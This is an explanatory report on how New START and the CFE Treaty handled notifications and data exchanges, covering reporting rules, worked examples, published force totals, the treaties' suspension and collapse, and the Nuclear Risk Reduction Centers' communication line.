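For the SS-25 in the example, New START would have required Russia to notify the United States by 28 February 1996, two days before the missile left Votkinsk. After that, Russia would have had five days to report each change in the database, such as the missile's arrival at the loading facility or its move to another base. It would also have had to report when the missile came off its launcher in 2008, because this made both the missile and the launcher non-deployed under New START. But the United States would have had no warning of the 1998 move and no record of the route.

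### Reloads and missile trains

Some critics thought New START had given up too much. In April 2010, soon after the signing, *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* raised two possible loopholes. It appeared on New Paradigms Forum, the website of Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official.

Ford was concerned that an SS-25 launcher can apparently be reloaded and fired again. As he read the treaty, Russia could send a launcher into the field with one or more nuclear-armed spare missiles and the vehicles to load them, and the treaty would not limit those spares.

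START I had several rules against this, besides its cap of 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers:

- It banned systems for rapid reload, and banned the practice itself.
- A mobile missile base could keep only two spare missiles of each type at its maintenance facility, and had to store them apart from any spare launchers.
- Each side could have no more than 30 transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a road-mobile missile and load it onto its launcher, with at most two for each type of missile in any deployment area.
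- Storage and repair sites for a type of missile had to be at least 100 kilometres from the deployment areas where that type was based.

Ford was right that New START did not limit the number of spare missiles, but he seems to have overlooked its rules on where they could be. A spare that followed a launcher through the forest would have violated the treaty.

The limit of 800 launchers and bombers does not fully address Ford's worry that one launcher could fire twice. New START had also removed the deployment areas that would have shown where to look for a reload vehicle. The military value of reloading is harder to judge, because it depends on whether a crew could find its spare missile and load it during a nuclear war.

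The dispute over trains was about New START's definition of a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled" device that carries it. A locomotive pulls a railcar, so a missile on a railcar might not meet the definition, and Russia might then be able to build missile trains outside the limits.

The State Department replied that the treaty did not mention rail-mobile launchers because neither side had any, and that any new ones would count as ICBM launchers. The American commentary supports this by defining a deployed launcher as one that contains an ICBM, whatever it is mounted on, with exceptions only for testing, training and space launches. The Senate recorded the same interpretation when it approved the treaty in December 2010.

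The State Department had the better argument about counting. But New START had no equivalent of START I's rules on garrisons, standard trains and notices of departure, so the United States and Russia would have had to negotiate a way to check any missile trains that Russia built. Russia worked on a new one in the 2010s but did not deploy it, so no such negotiation was needed.

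## What did New START require, and how did it run from 2011 to 2023?

New START's reporting rules are in Part Four of its Protocol, the technical document attached to the treaty. They follow START I's pattern, and most messages went through the same Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Each side had 45 days from 5 February 2011 to send its first full database, then updated it every six months with figures as of 1 March and 1 September.

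### The seven sections of Part Four

The deadlines in this table come from the American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

| Section | Subject | Main messages and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| I | General rules | None; all messages use Greenwich Mean Time |
| II | Data | Full update within 30 days of the end of each six-month period; most changes within 5 days |
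| III | Movements | Solid-fuelled missile leaves its plant: at least 48 hours before. Bomber visits of more than 24 hours. One major bomber exercise a year: 14 days before |
| IV | Launches | Every launch of an ICBM or SLBM, in advance; messages about exchanging recordings of test-flight data |
| V | Conversion and elimination | Intention: at least 30 days before. Start and completion: within 5 days of each. Plans for the year: within 20 days of New Year |
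| VI | Inspections | Arrival of an inspection team: at least 32 hours before. Lists of inspectors, flight plans |
| VII | Commission business | Requests for a meeting, with a reply due in 15 days; questions about earlier messages, and corrections to them |

The commission in Section VII is the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments were supposed to meet twice a year to settle disputes about the treaty.

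Section II also covered missiles still in development. A prototype entered the database as a non-deployed missile when it first reached a declared facility. After its twentieth test flight, or 30 days before its deployment, the state had to declare it a new type and give its length, diameter and weight. So a state could not keep a missile outside the treaty indefinitely by calling it experimental.

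The host country had at least 32 hours' notice that an inspection team was coming, but it usually learned which base the team wanted to inspect only after the team landed, when the team leader told the escorts in person.

### Five days for missiles, six months for warheads

Each side had to notify the other within five days of any event that changed the database, except when it added warheads to a missile or removed them. The other side learned the new warhead numbers at the next data exchange, which gave the total, the subtotals for ICBMs and SLBMs, and the number at each missile and submarine base.

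START I needed no such exception because it used fixed warhead numbers. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a notification of every change would have shown the other side how each missile was loaded almost day by day, which neither military is likely to have wanted.

The messages still gave indirect evidence about warheads. Suppose a submarine base declares 100 deployed missiles with 450 warheads on 1 March. In May one submarine enters a long overhaul, and its owner reports that 20 missiles have become non-deployed. If those missiles carried the average load of 4.5 warheads, the deployed total has fallen by about 90 warheads. The true figure could be 60 or 120, and the other side would have to wait until September for a new total. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, describes status changes as this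 kind of evidence, useful for spotting large and small shifts.

Inspections filled part of the gap. When a team arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year.

### Bombers away from home

The database listed a home base for each nuclear bomber. If a bomber visited another location for more than 24 hours, its owner had to report the visit and, later, its end. Under START I, owners had to report only visits to other declared facilities on their own territory. New START extended the rule to visits to any location, at home or abroad.

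When a bomber made a visit inside its own country, the owner had to name the specific location, but for a visit abroad the owner had to name only a geographic region. Although the rule was the same for both countries, it probably revealed more about Russia's bombers, since American bombers regularly deploy overseas and Russian ones mostly stay in Russia.

The database did not always show where a missile was. Russia tests some ICBMs at a leased range in Kazakhstan that was not a declared facility. Russia had to report within five days that a missile had gone there, but the database still listed the missile at the base it had left.

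### What New START left out

New START dropped START I's messages about relocations, missile trains and dispersals, as well as its yearly forecast of deployed forces. Each January the two sides exchanged only a list of the weapons they planned to convert or eliminate that year. START I had 153 kinds of message, while Sections II to VII of New START's Part Four have 42 numbered paragraphs, some of which cover more than one kind.

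The rules for removing weapons from the treaty's count were also far less demanding than START I's, according to the Congressional Research Service. To eliminate a bomber, a country could cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the body in two, and leave the pieces in view of satellites for 60 days. To convert a bomber or a submarine launch tube to non-nuclear use, it could follow a listed procedure or devise its own, as long as the result could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia later complained about the American conversions.

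In one way New START kept closer track of weapons than START I had, because it no longer counted an empty silo as full. Once a crew lifted a missile out, the owner had to report both as non-deployed. Take the earlier example of the base that sends a faulty missile to the plant and loads a spare in its place:

| Entry | 1 March | Missile leaves silo, 9 March | Missile reaches plant, 12 March | Spare loaded, 20 March |
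|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, at the base | 50 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Non-deployed, at the base | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-deployed, at the plant | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total on the books | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Message due by | | 14 March | 17 March | 25 March |

New START required three notifications, each with the missile's serial number, and the missile total stayed correct. START I required two for the same events, and its total was briefly wrong, at 56 missiles.

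### Five or six messages a day

Washington and Moscow had exchanged 23,609 notifications by 7 April 2022 (Bugos, 2022, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). That is an average of 5.8 a day over eleven years, or about three from each side. The Russian analyst Alexander Yermakov, writing in February 2026 as the treaty expired, also put the average at five to six a day. The total passed 25,000 before the exchange stopped.

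The two countries exchanged few messages for the number of weapons they had. In March 2021 they had 1,567 launchers and bombers between them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. About 2,100 messages a year is roughly 1.3 per launcher or bomber. The true rate was lower, because the count includes messages about spare missiles, inspectors' travel and commission meetings.

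The messages continued despite the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Inspections had been on hold since March 2020 because of COVID-19, and the commission had stopped meeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the two governments still exchanged their full databases as of 1 March. Russia also told Washington in advance about the first launch of its new Sarmat missile that April.

### Six numbers for the public

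Twice a year the State Department published three totals for each country, one for each of the treaty's limits. Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* called the first release "slim picking: just six numbers". Under START I, readers could trace every SS-27 missile to a particular base or plant, but the new fact sheets did not show how many missiles of each type Russia had.

The governments still received base-by-base data, but New START had no equivalent of START I's three-month rule on publication. Each government could publish data about its own forces, but it needed the commission's agreement to publish more than the totals for the other side's. For most of the treaty's life, only the State Department released the figures. Russia's Foreign Ministry began publishing them near the end, which Yermakov welcomed because he thought it had looked odd for the United States to report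 on Russia's compliance as if Russia were a junior party.

The 2011 figures below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and the 2012 figures come from the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012). "Deployed" means deployed missiles and bombers, and "launchers" means launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

| As of | US deployed | US warheads | US launchers | Russian deployed | Russian warheads | Russian launchers |
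|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 1,124 | 521 | 1,537 | 865 |
| 1 March 2012 | 812 | 1,737 | 1,040 | 494 | 1,492 | 881 |
| 1 September 2022 | 659 | 1,420 | 800 | 540 | 1,549 | 759 |
| 1 March 2023 | 662 | 1,419 | 800 | Not provided | Not provided | Not provided |
| Limit from February 2018 | 700 | 1,550 | 800 | 700 | 1,550 | 800 |

The United States had to make most of the cuts. Russia was already under two of the three limits when the treaty took effect and had to remove only 65 launchers and bombers to meet the third, while the United States had to remove 324. The US warhead count had fallen to 1,654 by March 2013, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2013). Both countries met all the limits around the deadline in early 2018, and after that the treaty mainly kept their arsenals from growing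 again.

The totals could still change considerably in six months. Between March and September 2022, the American warhead count fell from 1,515 to 1,420 while Russia's rose from 1,474 to 1,549, one below the limit. Such changes don't necessarily mean a build-up or a reduction, because a submarine entering or leaving a long overhaul can shift the total by dozens of warheads. Someone with only the six published numbers could not tell whether that had happened.

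### How the exchange stopped

In February 2021, a few days before the treaty was due to expire, the two governments extended it for five years, but inspections did not restart. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) blames Russia, saying that the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022 and that Russia refused an American inspection that August. Yermakov gives Russia's position, which was that Western flight bans and visa restrictions made it hard for its inspectors to travel and that American inspections were unacceptable during the war in Ukraine.

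On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced in his state-of-the-nation speech that Russia was suspending its participation. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before Russia would resume participation. Russia formally notified Washington on 28 February, stopped sending treaty notifications the same day, and did not provide its data update for 1 March.

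The United States responded by withholding its own data update on 30 March, after confirming that Russia would send no data. In May it published its three totals for transparency, though these were a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and said it would share no more test-flight data.

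The United States kept sending notices under two older agreements, one from 1988 covering missile launches and one from 1989 covering major bomber exercises. Russia said it would also continue its launch notices. These notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack, but neither side can use them to count the other's forces.

### Two legal cases and an objection about bombers

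The United States held that the suspension had no legal effect. In a diplomatic note of 14 March 2023, it told Russia that Russia was still bound by the treaty and that any failure to meet its obligations would be a further violation. The United States described its own withholding as countermeasures, which international law lets a state take to bring another back into compliance. Countermeasures have to be proportionate and reversible, so the United States warned Russia in advance and offered to resume everything if Russia did.

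Russia's Foreign Ministry relied on two grounds that treaty law recognises. It argued that hostile American policy had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Russia had signed. It also accused the United States of a material breach, partly because the United States had stopped counting bombers and submarine launch tubes after conversions that Russia did not accept as genuine.

The second ground seems a weak reason to stop every message. New START let each side devise its own conversion methods, and inspectors had the right to check that nobody had reversed them. The treaty also had a commission for such disputes, but Russia refused to meet in it after the suspension. The practical result was the same whichever government was right. If the suspension was valid, neither side owed the other data, and if it was not, the United States could withhold its data until Russia complied.

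The bomber rules gave Russia a more concrete objection, and Yermakov describes them as the final straw. Ukrainian forces were striking Russian air bases, apparently with the help of American intelligence, while the treaty required Russia to keep telling Washington where its bombers were. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones reached Engels, one of Russia's main bomber bases. If Russia moved bombers from there to a safer airfield for more than a day, it had to tell Washington which airfield.

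START I let a government suspend its notifications during an operational dispersal, but Part Four of New START had no such exception. New START let a state temporarily exempt a base from inspection in exceptional circumstances, but not from reporting.

But the objection doesn't explain everything Russia did. Bombers usually park in the open, so American satellites could find many of them without Russian notifications. Russia also stopped sending messages about silo missiles and submarines, which Ukraine had little prospect of attacking. Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, which suggests he also wanted to use the treaty as leverage.

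### Limits without data

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered a partial replacement for New START, under which both countries would keep to its central limits for one year after it expired. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had given no formal answer when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

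The proposal would not have restarted the data exchange. Yermakov describes it as a continuation of the previous three years, with no inspections or data but also no build-up. In those years the United States found that it could not certify that Russia was within the warhead limit.

Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, objected that New START had left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons and that China's arsenal was growing without any limit. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued to senators for accepting Putin's offer because, if the United States began adding warheads, Russia might be able to add them faster.

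Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. The United States may find that hard, because it was exactly at the limit of 800 launchers and bombers when it last published its figures. According to Yermakov, the US Navy has since asked for money to reopen four closed launch tubes on each of 12 submarines, or 48 in all. Even if it then retired its two oldest submarines, which have 20 open tubes each, it would have eight more open tubes than before.

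In May 2026 Trump brought up a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads with Xi Jinping and said he had received a positive response, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). In June the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said there were signals that Washington might discuss some nuclear questions, but that no dialogue was under way, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In August, six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions. In October Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming talks between the two countries, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

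Trump, Putin and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that before the meeting Trump spoke of discussing how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons, in which the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

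The declaration set no date for that dialogue and did not mention a treaty, and the leaders announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China. But he said three-way meetings between the leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

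## How did the CFE Treaty keep track of tens of thousands of tanks, guns and aircraft?

START I and New START could track missiles individually because each side had at most a few thousand weapons to report. The CFE ceilings allowed a combined 157,600 tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, more than thirty times the number of deployed missiles and bombers in the first START database. So CFE states listed their military units, such as brigades and air regiments, and how many weapons each held. They exchanged complete lists once a year. Between exchanges, they had to report a change in a unit's holdings only if it was 10 percent or more.

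### The December lists

The reporting rules are in the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, which is part of the treaty. Every state had to give every other state the following information:

| Subject | What the state declared |
|---|---|
| Command structure | Every formation and unit down to brigade, regiment or air wing, plus independent battalions and squadrons, and the headquarters above each |
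| National totals | Holdings of each type of weapon, and how many tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces were in each of the treaty's zones |
| Units and other sites | Each unit's name, peacetime location and holdings; the same for storage sites, repair units, training schools and military airfields |
| Weapons outside the armed forces | Those that internal security forces held, and those awaiting scrapping or export or in use for research |
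| Sites open to inspection | Which units were at each site, what they held, and where inspectors would enter the country |

States gave locations to the nearest 10 seconds of latitude and longitude. Ten seconds of latitude is about 300 metres, six times finer than START I usually required. Each unit had a permanent record number, which its state repeated in every later exchange. Weapons had no record numbers, and the lists showed how many tanks of each type a brigade had but not their serial numbers. An analyst could follow the brigade from year to year, even if it changed its name, but could not tell whether it still had the same tanks.

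The same weapons appeared in several places in the lists, so the receiving state could check that the entries agreed. A division's total had to equal the sum of its units' holdings. Holdings were also listed by site, and if one unit's tanks stood at another unit's barracks, the site list had to show which unit they belonged to.

States also had to declare some equipment that the treaty did not cap. The most important kind was the "look-alike", a vehicle with the same chassis and outward appearance as an armoured troop carrier but without room for a squad of soldiers. Without these entries, an inspector or a satellite analyst might have mistaken look-alikes for a violation. But a state could also hide capped vehicles by declaring them as look-alikes. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) accuses Russia of declaring some infantry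 fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later leaving them off its lists.

The lists were due on 15 December but had to be accurate as of 1 January, so each state was describing its forces about two weeks ahead. Each state also reported how many weapons of each type had entered or left service, and how many had entered or left the treaty's area, in the previous twelve months. Weapons that left the area and returned within seven days did not count. In principle, other states could use these totals to check one year's figures against the next, as under START I. But START I allowed this check for each base, while the CFE Treaty allowed it only for a whole country, because the yearly totals did not show which units had gained or lost weapons.

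If a state removed all its weapons from a declared site but its forces still used the site, it had to keep reporting the site for three years. This presumably made it harder to report that a site had no weapons and then return them unnoticed.

### Between Decembers

Two rules governed most of the messages between exchanges. A state had to give at least 42 days' notice of any permanent change to its declared command structure. When a unit's holdings in any of the five categories changed by 10 percent or more, the state had to report the new figure within five days.

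The second rule turned out to be ambiguous. The Protocol measured changes from the last annual exchange. If a brigade declared 50 tanks in December, reported a drop to 45 and then went back up to 50, its total matched the December figure, so its state did not have to report the increase. The other states would go on believing that the brigade had 45.

In May 1996 all thirty parties met in Vienna to review the treaty. In the *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996), they agreed to measure each change from the most recent update and to read "five days" as five working days. They also agreed to give 42 days' notice before creating or moving a unit or site that inspectors could choose to visit, and to report closures on the fifteenth of each month. But they listed the 10 percent rule among the matters that still needed a common understanding.

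The table shows how the rules would have applied in 1997 to an imaginary brigade that began the year with 50 tanks, 120 armoured combat vehicles and 24 artillery pieces.

| Date | Event | Change from last reported figure | Message due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 4 tanks go to another brigade | 50 to 46 tanks (8%) | None |
| 3 March | 1 more tank goes | 50 to 45 tanks (10%) | By 10 March |
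| 14 April | 4 more tanks go | 45 to 41 tanks (8.9%) | None |
| 12 May | 20 new tanks replace 20 old ones | None in the total | None |
| 2 June | The brigade leaves its barracks for a three-week exercise | None | None |
| 1 July | 3 howitzers arrive | 24 to 27 artillery pieces (12.5%) | By 8 July |
| 8 September | 11 armoured vehicles arrive | 120 to 131 vehicles (9.2%) | None |
| 1 November | The brigade moves to another division | Command structure | By 20 September |
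| 15 December | Annual exchange | Full list: 41 tanks, 131 vehicles, 27 artillery pieces | 15 December |

The brigade's state sends three messages in the year. From September to December, the other states believe the brigade has 45 tanks and 120 armoured vehicles, when it has 41 and 131. A START-style rule requiring a report for every change in the database would have produced at least six messages about weapons alone.

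The exercise in June shows a bigger difference from START I, which required notifications when missile launchers were relocated. CFE's 10 percent rule applied to the weapons assigned to a unit, wherever they were, and the Protocol did not require a message when tanks left their barracks or came back. The 1996 conference also left open how to treat weapons that were temporarily abroad on United Nations or OSCE missions but still belonged to their units at home.

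### What the threshold let through

START's negotiators had good reason to track each intercontinental missile, because a single one could carry ten warheads. A surprise offensive takes whole formations, so one tank more or less made no difference to whether a bloc could launch one. The CFE Treaty required a state to tell the others six weeks before creating a new brigade.

The threshold was also stricter for small units. In a squadron of ten helicopters, one helicopter is 10 percent, so the state had to report every arrival and departure, as under START.

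The rule's weakness was that it applied unit by unit, so small changes could add up. A country with 40 brigades of 50 tanks each could add four tanks to every brigade, an 8 percent increase, without notifying the other states. It would then have 160 more tanks, enough for three new brigades. The national ceiling would still apply, and the other states would learn of the increase by December if the country reported honestly. But for up to a year, their data could be off by 160 tanks without anyone having broken a reporting rule.

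The 10 percent rule also covered only combat and support units. Storage sites and repair units had to declare their holdings every December, but not under this rule. If a brigade permanently transferred ten tanks to a repair unit, the rule would require its state to report that the brigade had ten fewer tanks, but not where they had gone.

A more basic limit of the lists was that only governments filled them in. After the Soviet Union broke up, armed groups and breakaway regions held some of its tanks and guns. At the 1996 conference the parties expressed concern about weapons "unaccounted for and uncontrolled within the Treaty". According to the U.S. Department of State, much of this problem came from the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh.

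### Extra reports from the flanks

Besides its Europe-wide ceilings, CFE set lower ones for the "flank zone", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. These were meant to prevent a build-up there that might allow an encircling manoeuvre. From early 1993 Russia argued that the flank ceilings were too low for its security needs in a region that included the North Caucasus. Ukraine also objected to them.

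The parties settled the dispute in an annex to the 1996 document. It moved several Russian regions out of the flank zone, so that the old ceilings applied to a smaller area, and gave Russia until 31 May 1999 to comply. In return, the other states received more frequent data:

- Russia had to send a second set of figures each year for the whole of the original flank zone, six months after the December exchange.
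- It had to report every three months on Kushchevskaya, a site in southern Russia where it repaired armoured vehicles.
- In the Odessa region, Ukraine had to report changes of 5 percent instead of 10. With a brigade of 50 tanks, it would owe a message after losing three of them instead of five.
- Russia had to accept up to ten extra inspections a year, and Ukraine one.

The shorter interval for Kushchevskaya makes sense for a repair site, where vehicles come and go faster than they do at a brigade's barracks.

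Until the 1999 deadline, Russia could keep no more weapons in the old flank zone than it had reported there as of 1 January 1996. The U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997) gives these figures as 1,897 tanks, 4,397 armoured combat vehicles and 2,422 artillery pieces. The negotiators could agree on a freeze quickly because everyone already had the same numbers. A state that expected such a freeze might have been tempted to declare too many weapons, whereas in 1990 states had been tempted to declare too few.

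The agreement also covered armoured vehicles that Russia had marked "to be removed" in the January 1996 lists. Other states could use their extra inspections to check whether these vehicles had gone, and any that remained after 31 May 1999 would count against Russia's limits.

### The exchange of December 2008

By the end of 2008, Russia had not taken part in the system for a year. *CFE/CSBM* (2008), a cable to Washington from the US Mission to the OSCE, describes that December's exchange in Vienna. Of the thirty parties, 27 delivered their lists on paper. Russia delivered nothing, and Iceland had not yet submitted its usual statement that it had no weapons to declare. Belarus took part only in the parallel electronic exchange and blamed "technical problems" for the missing paper copy.

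Russia did provide the data it owed under the Vienna Document, a separate and much less detailed agreement on military transparency among OSCE states. The NATO parties, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine sent Russia their full CFE lists anyway.

The UK Ministry of Defence (2016) later published national totals for 27 of the parties. The table shows some of the figures for 1 January 2009, the date the December 2008 lists described. Each cell shows holdings, then the ceiling. The figures cover only weapons in the treaty area, so the American ones are small.

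| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 381 / 220 | 181 / 220 | 404 / 285 | 75 / 100 | 15 / 50 |
| Germany | 1,385 / 4,069 | 2,306 / 3,281 | 1,201 / 2,445 | 324 / 900 | 165 / 280 |
| Turkey | 2,453 / 2,795 | 3,055 / 3,120 | 3,217 / 3,523 | 304 / 750 | 32 / 130 |
| Ukraine | 2,792 / 3,200 | 3,937 / 5,050 | 3,228 / 3,600 | 525 / 800 | 161 / 250 |
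| United Kingdom | 328 / 1,015 | 1,459 / 3,176 | 357 / 636 | 434 / 900 | 242 / 356 |
| United States | 90 / 4,006 | 561 / 5,152 | 199 / 2,742 | 216 / 784 | 48 / 396 |

Most states were far below their ceilings. Azerbaijan was the only one of the 27 to exceed any of its ceilings, by 161 tanks and 119 artillery pieces, up from 99 and 64 a year earlier. It declared the excess openly, maintaining that it could not meet some of its obligations while foreign forces occupied part of its territory. It had stopped sending certain notifications for the same reason. By January 2016 it was declaring 520 tanks and 864 artillery pieces, three times its artillery ceiling.

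Azerbaijan's figures also show that states could disclose new weapons late in a yearly exchange. In December 2010 Azerbaijan reported that it had received 11 attack helicopters and 5 combat aircraft during 2009, and that one of the aircraft had crashed. This matches the change in its totals, from 15 to 26 helicopters and from 75 to 79 aircraft. But weapons that arrived in 2009 should have been in the list for 1 January 2010, which still showed 15 and 75, so the other states learned about them roughly a year late, from Azerbaijan itself.

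### From thirty states to three

Russia announced its suspension of the CFE Treaty on 14 July 2007. It took effect on 12 December, three days before that year's lists were due. The Dutch government's treaty database, which holds the parties' official notices, includes the legal exchange that followed. The treaty let a state withdraw but did not mention suspension. Russia argued that the right to withdraw included the lesser right to suspend. The United States and several other countries rejected this, much as the United States would reject Russia's suspension of New START in 2023.

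Russia stopped sending any treaty data, including the December lists, the July flank data, the quarterly reports on Kushchevskaya, and notices of structural changes and of changes of 10 percent or more. It also refused all inspections. In December 2010, as a gesture of goodwill, it gave the other parties consolidated figures, which listed 3,660 tanks against a ceiling of 6,350. The UK Ministry of Defence tables have no Russian figures for any later year.

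The other states went on sending Russia their own lists for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped, and Moldova followed in December. Britain said it hoped this would encourage Russia to return. These states still exchanged data with everyone else and kept to their ceilings. The sanction was probably weak, because Belarus, Russia's close ally, was still entitled to the same lists and could have passed them on.

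In 2015 Russia also announced that it would stop attending the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed the treaty, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). It gave notice of full withdrawal on 9 June 2023. Its reasons included NATO's enlargement, NATO members' failure to ratify the 1999 adaptation agreement, and Finland's entry into the alliance, which it called the last straw.

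The withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the American suspension would begin on 7 December and cover obligations to every other party (*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023). This went much further than the 2011 step because it also ended the data exchange among the allies and with states such as Ukraine.

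Each country filed its own notice, so the exchange shut down over about a year. Bulgaria's suspension took effect at once, Germany's and Türkiye's in April 2024, and Poland's that May. Spain was the last of NATO's 22 parties to give notice, in July 2024, and its suspension was to take effect three months later. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and the United States, said they had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn so that they could resume it later.

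Georgia and Moldova suspended too. Belarus suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023 and extended the suspension to all parties in June 2024. Kazakhstan gave notice on 2 December 2025, less than two weeks before that year's lists were due.

That leaves Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, which had filed no notice of suspension by August 2026. The treaty still formally requires them to send one another lists of their units and weapons every 15 December, but it is unclear whether they do. Azerbaijan had stopped some of its notifications long before the treaty collapsed, Ukraine is at war, and Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought each other repeatedly since the Soviet Union broke up.

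## How were the messages sent?

The nuclear notifications travelled over a direct line between Washington and Moscow. CFE messages went over a computer network that links almost every government in Europe. Both channels still work, although most of the treaty messages they carried have stopped.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

In the early 1980s, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed a pair of nuclear crisis offices. Their working group wanted the offices to watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, keep in contact during acts of nuclear terrorism and discuss nuclear doctrine. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had a much narrower job. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), American negotiators suggested various roles for the centers, including sending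 notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters.

The centres pass on notifications and do not negotiate. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, they also have no crisis-management role and are separate from the hotline, which is for heads of government. If Washington doubted a Russian figure, it could send a question through the centres, but diplomats had to settle any argument elsewhere. This narrow role helps make the centres fast. The two governments agree in advance what each kind of notification must contain, so staff don't need a senior official to approve every message.

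The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. They opened on 1 April 1988 and had exchanged 1,800 messages by the end of the year, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Almost all concerned the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union first sent messages between a pair of fax machines of the same make and model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol I to the Agreement* (1987) describes two satellite circuits between them, one through the international Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Statsionar system. A device encrypted each fax by combining it with random data from a floppy disk. Each government gave the other its encryption keys through its embassy. Operators could also type messages to each other to coordinate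 a transmission, and a printer kept a record. The United States supplied the equipment and the Soviet Union paid for its share. In the mid-1990s the two sides replaced the faxes with scanned files.

Each centre sends messages in its own language. In Washington, officers work in shifts day and night, translate what arrives and forward it to the agencies that need it. Staff at the two centres test the line together every two hours. New START produced only five or six messages a day, so hours of silence were normal, and staff needed the tests to know that the line still worked.

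Either side may also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, the State Department used the centre to tell Moscow that American forces had gone on higher alert and that the alert was not directed at Russia.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with an incident in 1995, when Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the Defence Ministry. They argue that a message through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the Defence Ministry, though someone there would still have had to warn the radar crews.

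### One message, field by field

New START's Annex on Notifications, which the US Department of Defense has published, contains 42 numbered formats. Format 3 reports a change in the database. Take the faulty missile from the earlier example, which reaches the plant on 12 March, and suppose that it is Russian and the year is 2014. The report might look like this, with imaginary details and without the optional fields, such as a submarine's name:

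| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message number | RNC/SOA 14-0212/3 |
| Reference | RNC/SOA 14-0197/3 |
| First change: type and category | Topol-M ICBM, non-deployed |
| First change: location | Base X, 52-10N, 046-20E |
| First change: unique identifier | 4471 |
| First change: change in number, new total | -001, 002 |
| First change: date | 12-MAR-2014 |
| Second change: type and category | Topol-M ICBM, non-deployed |
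| Second change: location | Plant Y, 56-30N, 052-40E |
| Second change: unique identifier | 4471 |
| Second change: change in number, new total | +001, 004 |
| Second change: date | 12-MAR-2014 |
| Remarks | Missile returned for repair |
| End of message | END OF RNC/SOA 14-0212/3 |

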